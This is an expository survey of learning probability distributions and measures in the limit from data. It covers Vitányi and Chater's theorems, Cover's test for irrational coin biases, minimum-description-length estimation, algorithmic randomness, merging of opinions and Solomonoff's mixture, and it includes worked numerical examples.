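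The learner can avoid this by using an approximate test. It calculates each probability to within 1/n and compares the distance with a fraction that exceeds the margin by between 1/n and 2/n. Every candidate that would pass the exact test also passes this one, and no candidate more than 3/n outside the margin passes. After 10,000 draws, 3/n is 0.0003, while the margin is 0.030. The proof still works because 3/n shrinks much faster than the margin. The true distribution fails only finitely often, and each wrong candidate eventually fails every test, starting a little later than it would with the exact test.

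To choose the finite set of outcomes, the learner adds up the candidate's approximate probabilities until the total is certain to exceed 1 − 1/√n. This search ends if the candidate's probabilities add up to 1. If they added up to only 0.9, the search would never end for n above 100. This is one reason every program on the list must compute a genuine distribution.

### Lists with members that nobody can confirm

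If the set is c.e., the learner runs the program that lists its members and takes the candidates in the order they appear. Every listed program is sound, so every test ends.

A co-c.e. set has a program that lists its non-members. The learner starts with a numbered list of all programs and crosses off each non-member when it is listed. Vitányi and Chater (2013), in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities*, an earlier version of the same work, describe the members as a scattered sublist of the original list. The beginning of this sublist becomes clear after a finite time, but nobody can say how long that will be.

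Until then, some programs the learner tests may never return an answer. The learner can run each test alongside the listing of non-members, stopping when the test ends or the program appears in the listing. One of these must happen, because members always return an answer and every non-member is eventually listed.

Suppose the first program for the true distribution is number 40, and that 25 of the 39 programs before it are non-members and the other 14 are members that compute the wrong distribution. The listing eventually removes the 25, and the data eventually rule out the 14. From then on the learner guesses program 40, except when the true distribution fails the test against the data by chance, which happens only finitely often. The learner never gets confirmation that program 40 belongs to the set, or even that it computes a distribution, only that it has not been listed as a non-member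 so far.

Vitányi and Chater's example of such a set is the set of programs that stay within a chosen time limit on every input. The limit for each input can be given by a function such as the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function. If a program exceeds the limit on some input, a finite computation can reveal this, so the set is co-c.e. No finite computation can show that a program stays within the limit on every input.

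Vitányi and Chater then convert each of these programs into one that approximates probabilities from below, with a total of at most 1. They remove a converted program if, for some n, its nth approximations to the probabilities of the first n outcomes add up to less than 1 − 1/n. The remaining programs compute genuine distributions. Their approximations never decrease, and the true probabilities add up to at most 1, so once the approximations add up to at least 1 − 1/n, none of them can be more than 1/n too low.

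### Which distributions a list can cover

The rational biases are the simplest case. A list can also include computable irrational biases such as 1/√2. For a finite set of outcomes, Vitányi and Chater build a larger class from the primitive recursive functions, which a program can list. They divide each of a function's values by the sum of those values, so a function with the values 1, 2 and 3 gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

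Their theorem also covers the primitive recursive distributions in general, and the distributions that programs can compute within a fixed time limit. They treat the second class as decidable, and therefore c.e., in the 2017 paper. The earlier version's co-c.e. construction is safer, because a program that stays within the limit on a million inputs may exceed it on the next.

Another class consists of stochastic grammars with rational probabilities, like those that Horning studied. Horning's learner needed a prior probability for each grammar, while this one only needs the grammars to be listed in some order. Some grammars must stay off the list because they do not define a probability distribution. Suppose a grammar replaces the symbol S with two copies of S with probability 2/3, and with the word "a" with probability 1/3. It produces a finished sentence only half the time and otherwise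 expands forever, so the probabilities of its sentences add up to 1/2 instead of 1. Vitányi and Chater note that a learner can also identify a Markov random field, a model of images in which each pixel depends on its neighbours, if its parameters are rational.

Vitányi and Chater conclude that there is no logical obstacle to learning the exceptions in a language from correct sentences alone. English speakers say "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing" but not "I enjoy to sing", and nobody gives children a list of such exceptions. Suppose that a candidate grammar gives "I enjoy to sing" a probability of 0.001, but its true probability is 0. The algorithm will reject the grammar once the margin falls below 0.001, which takes about 16.6 million sentences. Children, as Vitányi and Chater note, learn from only millions of words. The test is slow here because it uses the same margin for rare and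 common sentences. Seeing no instance of "I enjoy to sing" in 10,000 sentences would already be strong evidence against the grammar.

The conclusion also depends on how the sentences are generated. Heinz (2010), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, doubts that a fixed distribution generates every sentence a person hears in a lifetime, since so much of what people say depends on things other than language. This is a fair objection to using the theorem to explain how children learn language, but it doesn't make the theorem invalid.

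No list covers every computable distribution, and a class can be identifiable without being listable. Barmpalias, Fang and Stephan (2018), in *Equivalences between learning of data and probability distributions, and their applications*, prove that there are two classes of coins with computable biases such that some learner can identify each class, but no learner can identify their union. If Theorem 1 covered both classes, a learner could take candidates alternately from the two lists and identify every coin in either class. So at least one of the classes is identifiable even though Theorem 1 does not cover it.

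### Markov chains

Independent draws are a special case of a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. In an example of such a chain from Bienvenu and colleagues, the first bit is 0 and each later bit repeats the previous one with probability 4/5.

Vitányi and Chater extend their theorem to computable ergodic Markov chains. An ergodic chain has a single stationary distribution, which gives the long-run proportion of time spent in each state. These proportions must all be positive, and the observed proportions must converge to them. If a c.e. or co-c.e. set of programs includes one for the chain, a learner can almost surely identify the chain in the limit from a single run. Vitányi and Chater require programs to compute both the transition probabilities and the stationary distribution. If the chain has finitely many states, computing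 the transition probabilities is enough, because a program can then find the stationary distribution by solving linear equations.

Vitányi and Chater say only that the proof carries over with the necessary changes. One important change is that the learner has to count transitions instead of states. The sequence that repeats its last bit with probability 4/5 spends half its time at 0 and half at 1, just like a fair coin, so the learner cannot tell the two apart by how often each state occurs. But in 1,000 steps, the bit will repeat about 800 times in that sequence and about 500 times with the fair coin.

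In a chain with finitely many states, each move from state i is an independent draw from the transition probabilities of i, so the argument for independent draws applies to each state separately. An ergodic chain returns to every state infinitely often, so the learner can use the same test for each state, with the number of visits in place of n. If a chain leaves a state and never returns, the learner gets only finitely many draws from that state and may never identify the state's transition probabilities.

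### Angluin's result of 1988

Dana Angluin had proved a similar theorem in the technical report that introduced her random-sampling model of language learning. As Vitányi and Chater describe it, the target belongs to a list of distributions q₁, q₂, …, and a single program, given i, an outcome and a permitted error, approximates that outcome's probability under qᵢ to within that error. A learner can then identify the target in the limit from independent draws.

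Angluin's proof uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between observed and predicted cumulative frequencies. It also uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which gives the exact size of the fluctuations that recur forever in an infinite sequence of draws. For a fair coin, these fluctuations in the frequency of heads are about 0.0011 after a million tosses, compared with Vitányi and Chater's margin of 0.0037, so a tighter test than theirs would also work.

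Mehrotra and colleagues note that the same report also proves that random draws don't help if the distribution can be anything. Heinz stresses that the positive result therefore comes from restricting the distributions to ones a program can list and compute, not from any special power of statistical learners. He adds that the learner is impractical because it essentially works through an ordered list of every possibility.

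Vitányi and Chater's theorem makes no more distributions identifiable from independent draws than Angluin's does, although they call it strictly stronger because c.e. and co-c.e. sets include more than the computable sets. For a c.e. list, the single program that Angluin requires only has to find the ith program on the list and run it. The co-c.e. case is new in form, but a learner can repair the programs that may turn out to be non-members. A repaired program follows the original's approximations as long as they are converging to a distribution at a set rate. It waits for each new approximation until that arrives or the original is found to be a non-member. If the original is found to be a non-member, the repaired program keeps its last approximation, adjusted to add up to 1, as its final answer. Every repaired program therefore computes a distribution, and those made from members compute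 the same distributions as before. A program can list all the repaired programs, so Angluin's theorem applies to them.

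## When the true distribution may not be on the list

Vitányi and Chater's guarantee assumes that the list contains the true distribution. If it does not, every candidate is wrong, so the frequency-matching rule eventually rejects each one for good.

The learner's guess then depends on how close the candidates come to the truth. Suppose the list is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … and the coin has a bias of 0.7. After some point no candidate passes, and the rule falls back on its default guess, the first on the list. The learner settles on 1/2 even though the data have ruled it out. It could avoid this mistake by answering "none of these" whenever no candidate passes.

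That repair does not help if the list contains all the rational biases, because some rational always lies within the margin. If the true bias is 1/√2 and the observed frequency stays close to it, the learner guesses 1/2 until about toss 110, then 2/3 until about toss 5,240, 5/7 until about toss 240,000, 7/10 until about toss 246,000 and 12/17 until about toss 10.8 million. The guesses get closer to 1/√2, but they are all wrong and never stop changing.

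### Cover's problem

Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, asked whether a learner can tell when a coin's bias is not on a fixed list, such as the rationals. After each toss, the learner must either name the listed number that equals the bias or answer that none does, and it may make only finitely many mistakes. Cover gave two reasons to expect failure. The observed frequency is always rational, so it seems to offer no grounds for calling the bias irrational. Also, any interval around that frequency contains infinitely many rationals and irrationals.

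Cover's solution limits how far down the list the learner may look. The learner reconsiders its answer only at certain decision times. At the jth decision time, which comes after n tosses, it takes three steps.

1. It marks the interval of all biases within δ of the observed frequency, where δ = (1 + ε)√(ln ln n / 2n) for some fixed ε > 0.
2. It finds the first number on the list that lies in this interval.
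3. If that number's position on the list is no higher than a threshold k, it gives that number as its answer. Otherwise it answers "none".

The threshold grows without limit, but slowly enough that the sum of kδ over all the decision times is finite. The decision times must therefore be spread out, because if the learner reconsidered after every toss, the sum of δ alone would be infinite.

For example, let the decision times be 16, 256, 4,096, …, each 16 times the one before, and let the thresholds be 2, 4, 8 and so on. The table uses the list 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, … with ε = 0.1, and assumes that the observed frequency equals the true bias.

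| Tosses | δ | Threshold | First in interval if the bias is 5/7 | Answer | First in interval if the bias is 1/√2 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.0636 | 4 | 2/3 (3rd on list) | 2/3 | 2/3 (3rd) | 2/3 |
| 4,096 | 0.0177 | 8 | 5/7 (16th) | none | 5/7 (16th) | none |
| 65,536 | 0.0047 | 16 | 5/7 (16th) | 5/7 | 12/17 (91st) | none |
| 1,048,576 | 0.00123 | 32 | 5/7 (16th) | 5/7 | 12/17 (91st) | none |

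With the first coin, the learner wrongly answers "none" after 4,096 tosses because the threshold has not yet reached 5/7. With the second, the interval always contains some fraction, but from then on any such fraction is too far down the list to qualify.

Cover proved that the procedure almost surely makes only finitely many mistakes if the bias is on the list. This holds for the same reasons as for the frequency-matching rule, and because the threshold eventually passes the true bias's position. If the bias is not on the list, the procedure also almost surely makes only finitely many mistakes, unless the bias belongs to an exceptional set of total length 0, meaning that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover it. A bias picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 falls outside this set with probability 1.

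Cover saw the procedure as a version of Occam's razor that can also reject every explanation, and applied it to physics. In 1971 the mathematician Armand Wyler had proposed a formula, built from π and small whole numbers, for the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The formula agreed with experiment to one part in a million. By Cover's rule of thumb, a formula is acceptable only if its position on the list multiplied by the experimental error is much less than 1. Wyler's formula would therefore have to appear well before the millionth place on a list drawn up without knowledge of the measured value. Cover thought it would not, and concluded that the formula was too complex for the evidence.

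### The biases it gets wrong

An unlisted bias causes trouble at a decision time only if it lies within about 2δ of one of the first k numbers on the list. These biases have a total length of at most 4kδ. The products kδ have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, applied this time to biases instead of tosses, the biases that cause trouble at infinitely many decision times have total length 0. In the example above, the biases that could cause trouble at the tenth decision time or later together take up about 1% of the interval from 0 to 1.

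The exceptional biases are unlisted numbers with extremely close approximations early on the list. One is the decimal 0.110001000…, which has 1s in places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, and 0s elsewhere. It is irrational, but cutting it off after one of its 1s gives a fraction that agrees with it to a great many decimal places. With the thresholds above, each of the longer fractions comes within the threshold while the interval is still too wide to exclude it. The learner keeps naming a fraction, returning to "none" when the interval has shrunk, and later naming another fraction. This number is computable, so adding it to the list would fix this failure, but other exceptions would remain.

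No procedure can remove all the exceptions. Suppose a learner is almost surely right in the limit about every rational bias. If the bias is 1/2, then after some number of tosses the learner answers "rational" with probability at least 99%. The probability of an answer after a fixed number of tosses changes continuously with the bias, so it is still at least 98% throughout some small interval around 1/2. The same argument applies to another rational in that interval, at a later toss, and gives a smaller interval inside the first. We can repeat this forever, choosing each new interval to exclude the next rational on a list of all rationals. The intervals can be chosen to shrink to a single number, which must be irrational. If that number is the bias, the learner answers "rational" infinitely often with probability at least 98%.

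*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) derives the same impossibility from a general criterion. Under this criterion, a learner can distinguish two sets of coin biases in the limit, without exceptions, exactly when each set is a countable union of sets that are closed within the two sets combined. The rationals are such a union, since each single number is a closed set, but the irrationals are not. The criterion also shows that a learner can always distinguish some sets whose members lie arbitrarily close together, such as the rational biases and those of the form √2 plus a rational, even though every interval contains both kinds. Both sets are countable, so the learner can list each one and compare how early a number near the observed frequency appears in each list.

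The exceptional set is small in length but topologically large. Wu and Santhanam (2020), in *Prediction with Eventual Almost Sure Guarantees*, show that if a learner handles every rational bias, the irrational biases it handles form a meagre set, which is a countable union of sets that each leave a gap inside every interval. In this sense, the learner fails on most irrational biases. Whether length or topology is the relevant measure depends on how the coin is chosen. A uniform random choice would almost surely avoid the exceptions, but an opponent who knew the procedure could choose one. Devroye and Lugosi (2002), in *Almost sure classification of densities*, point out that Cover's criterion is asymmetric, since it allows a few failures off the list but none on it.

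### Eight memory states

Cover's procedure uses the frequency of heads, which takes more and more memory to store. *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter of a Coin* (Hirschler and Cover, 1975) proved that eight memory states are enough to decide whether the bias is on the list, again with an exceptional set of length 0.

Their learner looks for exact patterns in the tosses. To test for a bias of 1/2, it can check whether the next 1,000 tosses are 500 heads followed by 500 tails. This is extremely unlikely with any coin, but about 700 million times likelier with a fair coin than with one of bias 0.6. If the learner repeats the check a suitable number of times, it will almost certainly see the pattern at least once with the fair coin and almost certainly never see it with the biased coin. One bit of memory records whether the current block still fits the pattern, a second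 records whether any block has succeeded, and a third holds the current verdict, which makes eight possible memory states. In later cycles the learner tests more numbers from the list, with longer patterns and more repetitions.

The learner saves memory but needs an enormous amount of time, with more than 10³⁰⁰ repetitions for the 1,000-toss pattern. It also needs the number of the current toss, which its eight states do not store. Its output indicates only whether the bias is on the list, not which number it is. No fixed number of states is enough to identify the bias, because each state can hold only one answer and the list is infinite.

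### Sets too large to list

*Can One Decide the Type of the Mean from the Empirical Measure?* (Kulkarni and Zeitouni, 1990) extends Cover's result to some uncountable sets. The set must be a union of growing parts, and widening the mth part slightly on all sides must add a length of less than 1/m². For a countable set, the mth part can be the first m numbers on the list.

The Cantor set also qualifies. It is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After m rounds, 2ᵐ pieces remain, with a total length of (2/3)ᵐ, so the set has length 0, though it is uncountable. The learner divides its data into longer and longer batches and checks whether the average of the mth batch falls in or very near the pieces left after m rounds. As in Cover's theorem, it is eventually right about every bias in the set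 and about all biases outside it except a set of length 0.

A learner cannot name the exact bias in this case because the Cantor set has more members than there are possible guesses. But it can identify which part of the set contains the bias if the set is split into countably many parts, any two of which are a positive distance apart. For example, it can tell whether the bias is in the left or right half of the Cantor set.

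### Enough data but no program

Cover's theorem applies to every countable list, including lists that no program can produce. The computable biases are countable, so a list of all of them exists. If an oracle supplied this list, with each number to any required precision, the learner could use the frequency-matching rule to identify any computable bias almost surely. If the bias were guaranteed to be computable, the learner would not need the answer "none", so there would be no exceptional set.

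The tosses therefore contain enough information to identify every computable bias. The same holds for independent draws from any computable distribution, since there are only countably many of those too. In Gold's theorem on languages, by contrast, the learner fails for lack of information.

Without the oracle, a learner that goes through all programs in order may get stuck on one that never prints its next digit, or give up on a slow one that computes the true bias. Cover noted that when the list contains all computable numbers, no program can calculate which listed number is the first in the interval. He therefore suggested listing only the numbers that primitive recursive operations generate from the integers, which include all the rationals and Wyler's formula.

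The lack of a computable list does not by itself prove that every algorithm fails, since some classes are identifiable without being listable. Bienvenu and colleagues proved in a separate theorem that every algorithm does fail in this case.

### Choosing the shortest description

The same distinction between data and computation lies behind a disagreement over a rule that Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover published in 1991. Given a sample x₁, …, xₙ, their learner chooses the candidate q that minimises

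L(q) + log₂ 1/(q(x₁) × … × q(xₙ)).

L(q) is the number of bits needed to describe q, and the second term is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the data with a code designed for q. Horning's learner does the same thing if it gives each grammar q a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L(q)).

Suppose a coin has bias 1/3, and 1/3 takes ten bits more to describe than 1/2. Each toss takes one bit to encode under the hypothesis 1/2 and about 0.918 bits under 1/3. If a third of the tosses are heads, the saving exceeds ten bits at toss 123, and the learner switches to 1/3. Using the observed frequency itself as the hypothesis would make the encoded data only about 0.7 bits shorter on average than using 1/3, which is far less than the extra bits needed to describe a fraction with a large denominator.

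The rule can identify the true distribution p exactly if p is among the candidates. For any wrong candidate q, the probability that its total is ever as small as p's is at most 2^(L(p) − L(q)). No candidate's description is the beginning of another's, so the sum of 2^(−L(q)) over all candidates is at most 1. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many wrong candidates ever have a total as small as p's, and each of their totals eventually becomes and stays larger than p's.

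If p is not among the candidates, the rule can still approach it. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, give the formula for what they call the index of resolvability, a measure of how accurately n observations can pin down p. It is the minimum over q of

L(q)/n + D(p‖q),

where the relative entropy D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per observation that it costs to use a code for q when the data come from p. For a coin of bias 1/√2 and rational candidates, the index tends to 0 as n grows, because ever more complex fractions become worth their description. For a listed distribution, it is at most L(p)/n.

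Barron and Cover concluded that a true density with a finite description is "exactly discovered for all sufficiently large sample sizes". Vitányi and Chater object that no program can carry out the minimisation over all computable distributions, because it would need a list of the candidates with their description lengths, which no program can produce. If L(q) is the Kolmogorov complexity of q, the lengths are also not computable. The objection does not refute the claim that the minimum eventually falls on the true distribution.

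Vitányi and Chater also argue that with infinitely many candidates, a learner can never know when it has reached the minimum. This claim is too strong if a program can list the candidates in order of description length, because the learner can then stop after a finite search, as Horning's learner does. It still cannot know whether a larger sample would change the result.

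## Dependent data and the prediction of the next observation

The frequency-matching rule works because the frequency of an outcome approaches its probability. This requires the same random choice to recur, which doesn't happen in many sources. In an English text, for example, each letter depends on the ones before it. When Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text from the preceding ones, they often needed only one or two guesses. Vitányi and Chater cite his conclusion that English takes little more than one bit per letter to encode, compared with more than four if the letters were independent. A table of letter frequencies leaves out most of this structure.

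In a Markov chain, the learner can count transitions instead. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a source in which the next bit can depend on events much further back. The first bit is 1, and after k zeros in a row the next bit is 1 with probability p/(k + 1). For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the frequency of 1s tends to 0. The learner can still recover p using only the bits that directly follow a 1, because each of these is 1 with probability p and there are almost surely infinitely many of them.

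When data are dependent, observed frequencies sometimes can't be used to estimate a probability. Suppose a machine picks 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, then repeats the chosen bit forever. Each run contains only one random choice, so p can't be determined from a run, however long it is.

Vitányi and Chater know of no general counterpart to the law of large numbers for dependent data. They therefore use a different criterion for whether a measure fits a sequence, and require the learner only to find a measure that fits the data, not necessarily the one that produced them.

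### Measures as forecasts

For a measure μ, let μ(x) be the probability that the data begin with the finite sequence x. The empty sequence has probability 1, and the probability of x is the sum of the probabilities of all its extensions by one symbol:

μ(x) = Σₐ μ(xa).

For example, suppose a source starts with 0 and then repeats its last bit with probability 4/5. The probability that the data begin with 0011 is 1 × 4/5 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.128.

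Every measure gives a forecast of the next symbol. After a string x, the probability that the next symbol is a is μ(xa)/μ(x), as the survey *Randomness* explains. In the example, the probability of another 1 after 0011 is 4/5. Conversely, a forecast for every possible past determines a measure, because multiplying the forecasts gives the probability of any finite sequence.

### Kolmogorov complexity and typical sequences

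The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a finite sequence x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Vitányi and Chater use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. A program that prints 1,000 heads takes only a few dozen bits, because it needs only the number 1,000 and an instruction to repeat "heads". Most sequences of 1,000 tosses have no such short program. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences can have one.

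An infinite sequence is typical for a computable measure if it passes every computable test of randomness for that measure. Such a test might check the frequency of heads, or whether heads and tails alternate too regularly. There are infinitely many tests, but a single number can replace them all. The randomness deficiency of x₁, x₂, … with respect to μ is

sup over n of [log₂ 1/μ(x₁…xₙ) − K(x₁…xₙ)],

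where "sup" means the smallest number that no value in the brackets exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number. The sequence is typical exactly when its deficiency is finite.

The first term is roughly the number of bits a code designed for μ needs to encode the first n symbols, and the second is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs them. If the difference grows without limit, the sequence has some regularity that μ does not account for. The table compares two sequences of 1,000 tosses.

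| Sequence | Shortest program | Code for a fair coin | Code for a coin that always lands heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All heads | A few dozen bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Irregular, half heads | About 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | None, since the sequence has probability 0 |

For a fair coin, the all-heads sequence has a difference of more than 900 bits after 1,000 tosses and more than 999,000 after a million. Its deficiency is infinite, so it is not typical for a fair coin, but it is typical for a coin that always lands heads. An irregular sequence in which half the tosses are heads can be typical for a fair coin. It is not typical for a coin of bias 0.6, because a code designed for that coin needs about 1.029 bits per toss, so the difference grows by about 29 bits every 1,000 tosses.

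A source almost surely produces a sequence that is typical for it. If a beginning x of the sequence has a difference greater than d, its probability μ(x) is less than 2^(−d) × 2^(−K(x)). The sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all x is at most 1, because no program is the beginning of another. So the probability that the difference ever exceeds d is at most 2^(−d).

### An algorithm that finds a fitting measure

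Vitányi and Chater's Theorem 2 concerns a c.e. or co-c.e. set of programs that all compute measures. If the data are typical for at least one of these measures, then some algorithm identifies one such measure in the limit.

No program can compute K, so the learner cannot calculate a deficiency, but it can find better and better lower bounds on it. The learner runs all programs in parallel, and whenever one prints the first j symbols of the data, that program's length is an upper bound on K(x₁…xⱼ). Finding a shorter program or observing more data can raise the lower bound on the deficiency but never reduce it.

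The remaining difficulty is that a finite deficiency and an infinite one can look the same for any length of time. A bound that has reached 50 may stop there or go on rising forever. The learner deals with this by allowing larger deficiencies further down its list:

1. It makes a list in which every measure appears infinitely often, such as μ₁, μ₁, μ₂, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, ….
2. After n observations, it improves its lower bounds on the deficiencies for the first n entries.
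3. It names the first of these entries whose position on the list is larger than its current bound. If there is none, it names the first entry.

Suppose μ₁ is a coin that always lands heads, μ₂ is a fair coin, and μ₃ is a coin with bias 0.6. The data are typical for the fair coin, with a deficiency of 6.

| Position | Measure | Deficiency | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | Always heads | Infinite | Rejected when the first tail appears |
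| 3, 5 | Fair coin | 6 | Rejected when the bound reaches the position |
| 6 | Bias 0.6 | Infinite | Rejected when the bound reaches 6 |
| 8 | Fair coin | 6 | Never rejected |

The learner settles on the eighth entry. It rejected the fair coin twice before that, which is why each measure has to appear on the list more than once.

In the general case, the learner rejects an entry once the lower bound on its deficiency reaches its position in the list. These bounds never fall, so the learner never outputs a rejected entry again except as the default. If an entry is never rejected, its deficiency is at most its position and therefore finite, so its measure fits the data. At least one such entry exists, because some measure on the list has a finite deficiency d and appears again after position d. The learner eventually rejects the finitely many entries before the first such entry and then settles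 on it.

Vitányi and Chater compare the method to the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The method and the h-index both compare a position on a list with a quantity attached to that position. If the set is co-c.e., the learner also removes programs as they turn out not to belong to the set.

For example, the theorem covers measures whose forecasts come from primitive recursive functions. Vitányi and Chater turn these functions into probabilities as they do for Theorem 1.

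The method can be extremely slow because it depends on a search for short programs. Suppose the data are the binary digits of π. A short program prints the first million digits, so their deficiency for a fair coin is nearly a million bits. But the learner's bound on the deficiency may stay low, and the learner may keep selecting the fair coin, until the search reaches a program that calculates π.

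### Certain and almost sure success

Theorem 2 guarantees success on every sequence that meets its condition, whereas Theorem 1 guarantees it only almost surely, because the theorems make different assumptions. Theorem 1 assumes independent draws, and a fair coin can in principle land heads forever, which would mislead the learner. Theorem 2 excludes this sequence unless it is typical for some measure on the list. But if we know only that a measure on the list produced the data, the data are typical for that measure only almost surely. The learner then also succeeds only almost surely, so Theorem 2 is no more reliable in practice than Theorem 1.

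In 2017 Vitányi and Chater called the two theorems incomparable for this reason. In an earlier version, which covers only finitely many outcomes in the dependent case, they correctly described the result for independent draws as a corollary of the result for dependent data. A list of distributions can be turned into a list of measures for independent draws, and the data are almost surely typical for the true measure. They can't be typical for any other measure on the list, because the observed frequencies approach only one set of probabilities. So a learner that finds a fitting measure has found the true distribution. The frequency-matching rule is still the better method for independent draws, because it doesn't have to search for short programs.

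### Why several measures can fit

In general, the fitting measure is not unique. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a machine M′ that tosses a coin, then prints zeros forever on heads or imitates another machine M on tails. Any sequence typical for M is also typical for M′. The measure of M′ gives each beginning of the sequence at least half the probability that M gives it, so the deficiency increases by at most one bit. Repeating the construction gives infinitely many measures that fit the same data.

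Data from a single run cannot show whether M or M′ produced them. M′ tosses its coin only once, before the first observation, so the observations cannot show that the coin could have landed differently. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees a measure that could have generated the data, and a learner cannot expect more than that.

The difference between two fitting measures can also be spread over the whole sequence. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, restate a theorem of Vovk from 1987 that shows how large it can be. Take two computable measures that give every finite sequence a positive probability, and a sequence that is typical for one of them. It is typical for the other exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between their forecasts along the sequence have a finite sum. For two forecasts p and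 q of the next bit, this squared distance is

(√p(0) − √q(0))² + (√p(1) − √q(1))².

When both forecasts are close to 1/2, this is approximately the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1.

Suppose a coin lands heads at toss t with probability 1/2 + 1/(t + 2). The squared differences between these probabilities and 1/2 are 1/(t + 2)², which have a finite sum, so this coin and a fair coin have the same typical sequences. A learner with both on its list may settle on the wrong one. If the probability is 1/2 + 1/√(t + 4) instead, the squared differences are 1/(t + 4), which have an infinite sum. This coin also approaches a fair one, but so slowly that no sequence is typical for both.

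### Whether forecasts can be reliable

A learner that has found a measure that fits the data may still give wrong forecasts. Vitányi and Chater illustrate this with the sequence a, a, a, …, which is typical for two sources. The first always produces a. The second produces k a's, then either switches to b forever, with probability 1/2, or continues with a forever. After k a's, the probability that the next symbol is a is 1 under the first source and 1/2 under the second. They conclude that with dependent data "there is in general no reliable predictor for the next symbol".

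The example does not support such a strong conclusion, because a learner that has chosen the wrong source gives only one bad forecast. Both sources forecast a with certainty until k a's have appeared, and they differ only in their forecast of the next symbol. If that symbol is a, both forecast a forever. If it is b, the first source is ruled out and the learner drops it.

Any other measure for which the sequence a, a, a, … is typical can give b an even chance only finitely many times. Such a measure must give the entire infinite run a positive probability, and each time it gives b an even chance and a appears instead, the probability of the data so far halves. If the probability of the entire run is 1/8, this can happen at most three times.

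The example does show that a bad forecast may come long after the learner has settled. If k is a billion, the learner could settle on the second source within 100 observations and give its one bad forecast a billion observations later. This can't happen with independent draws, where the forecasts are exact once the learner has settled on the true distribution.

Vovk's theorem supports a more optimistic conclusion about dependent data in general. If a sequence is typical for two measures, the squared distances between their forecasts have a finite sum, so the forecasts must converge. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, gives a short proof for sequences of bits. The proof uses the fact, also described by Lenhart (2024) in *Predictability and Randomness*, that a sequence is typical for a computable measure exactly when that measure is an optimal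 predictor for it. Optimal here means that no other computable measure can give the beginnings of the sequence more than a constant multiple of the probability that the optimal one gives them.

Suppose a sequence is typical for both P and Q, and let R be the measure whose forecast is always the average of theirs. The average of two different numbers is always greater than their geometric mean, so each disagreement between P and Q raises the probability R gives the data relative to the geometric mean of theirs. For example, if P gives the next observed bit a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.5, R gives it 0.7, which is about 1.04 times their geometric mean of about 0.671. After 100 such disagreements, the probability R gives the data would be about 70 times the geometric mean. If this continued forever, R would outperform at least one of P and Q by an unlimited factor, which is impossible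 because both are optimal. The squares of the disagreements must therefore have a finite sum.

This applies to Theorem 2. If the true source is computable, the data are almost surely typical for it, and the learner settles on a measure for which the data are also typical. The learner's forecasts along the data therefore converge to the correct ones, even if it has chosen the wrong measure.

### Agreement about the whole future

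Two sources can assign the same probabilities to the next symbol but different probabilities to longer sequences. Vitányi and Chater's two sources give identical next-symbol probabilities until k a's have appeared. During that time, the first assigns probability 1 to a continuing forever, while the second assigns it probability 1/2. These two probabilities become equal only after the (k + 1)th symbol.

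David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that forecasts of the whole future also converge under a simple condition. Suppose P is the true measure, and Q gives positive probability to every event that P does. Then, with probability 1 under P, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, including events about the entire infinite future, tends to 0 as they are conditioned on more data. This is called the merging of opinions.

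The condition is asymmetric. In the example, it holds if the true source always produces a and the forecaster uses the source that might switch. It fails if the two are swapped, because the source that always produces a assigns probability 0 to a switch to b. Vitányi and Chater mention the theorem immediately after their claim that there is no reliable predictor, but don't apply it to their example.

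Economists have used a weaker version of the theorem that covers only the next step. Huttegger and colleagues describe how Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied such results to infinitely repeated games. If the players' beliefs give a positive probability to everything that has a positive probability under the actual course of play, rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

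Huttegger and colleagues also prove that merging can define typicality. They compare a computable measure ν that gives every finite sequence a positive probability with other such measures μ. They count μ as close enough to ν if the expected value of ln(ν(x)/μ(x)), over beginnings x drawn from ν, stays below some fixed number however long x is. A sequence is typical for ν exactly when, for every μ that is close enough, the relative entropies between the next-step forecasts of ν and μ along the sequence have a finite sum.

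### Solomonoff's mixture

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction does not choose between measures. It gives each candidate μᵢ a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and forecasts with the mixture

M(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

For example, suppose Vitányi and Chater's two sources each have weight 1/2. After k a's, the mixture assigns probability 0.75 to another a, so it is wrong by 0.25 whichever source is the true one. If the next symbol is a, the weight of the source that never switches rises to 2/3 and the other's falls to 1/3. Both sources then forecast a forever, so the mixture's later forecasts are perfect, but the weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3 and the true source is never identified.

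In general, if the true measure μ has weight w, the mixture gives any data at least w times their true probability. The relative entropy between μ and M over the whole sequence is therefore at most ln(1/w). It is also the sum of the expected relative entropies of the individual forecasts, each of which is at least twice the squared error in the forecast of the next bit. The expected total of the squared errors, over the entire infinite sequence, is therefore at most

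½ ln(1/w).

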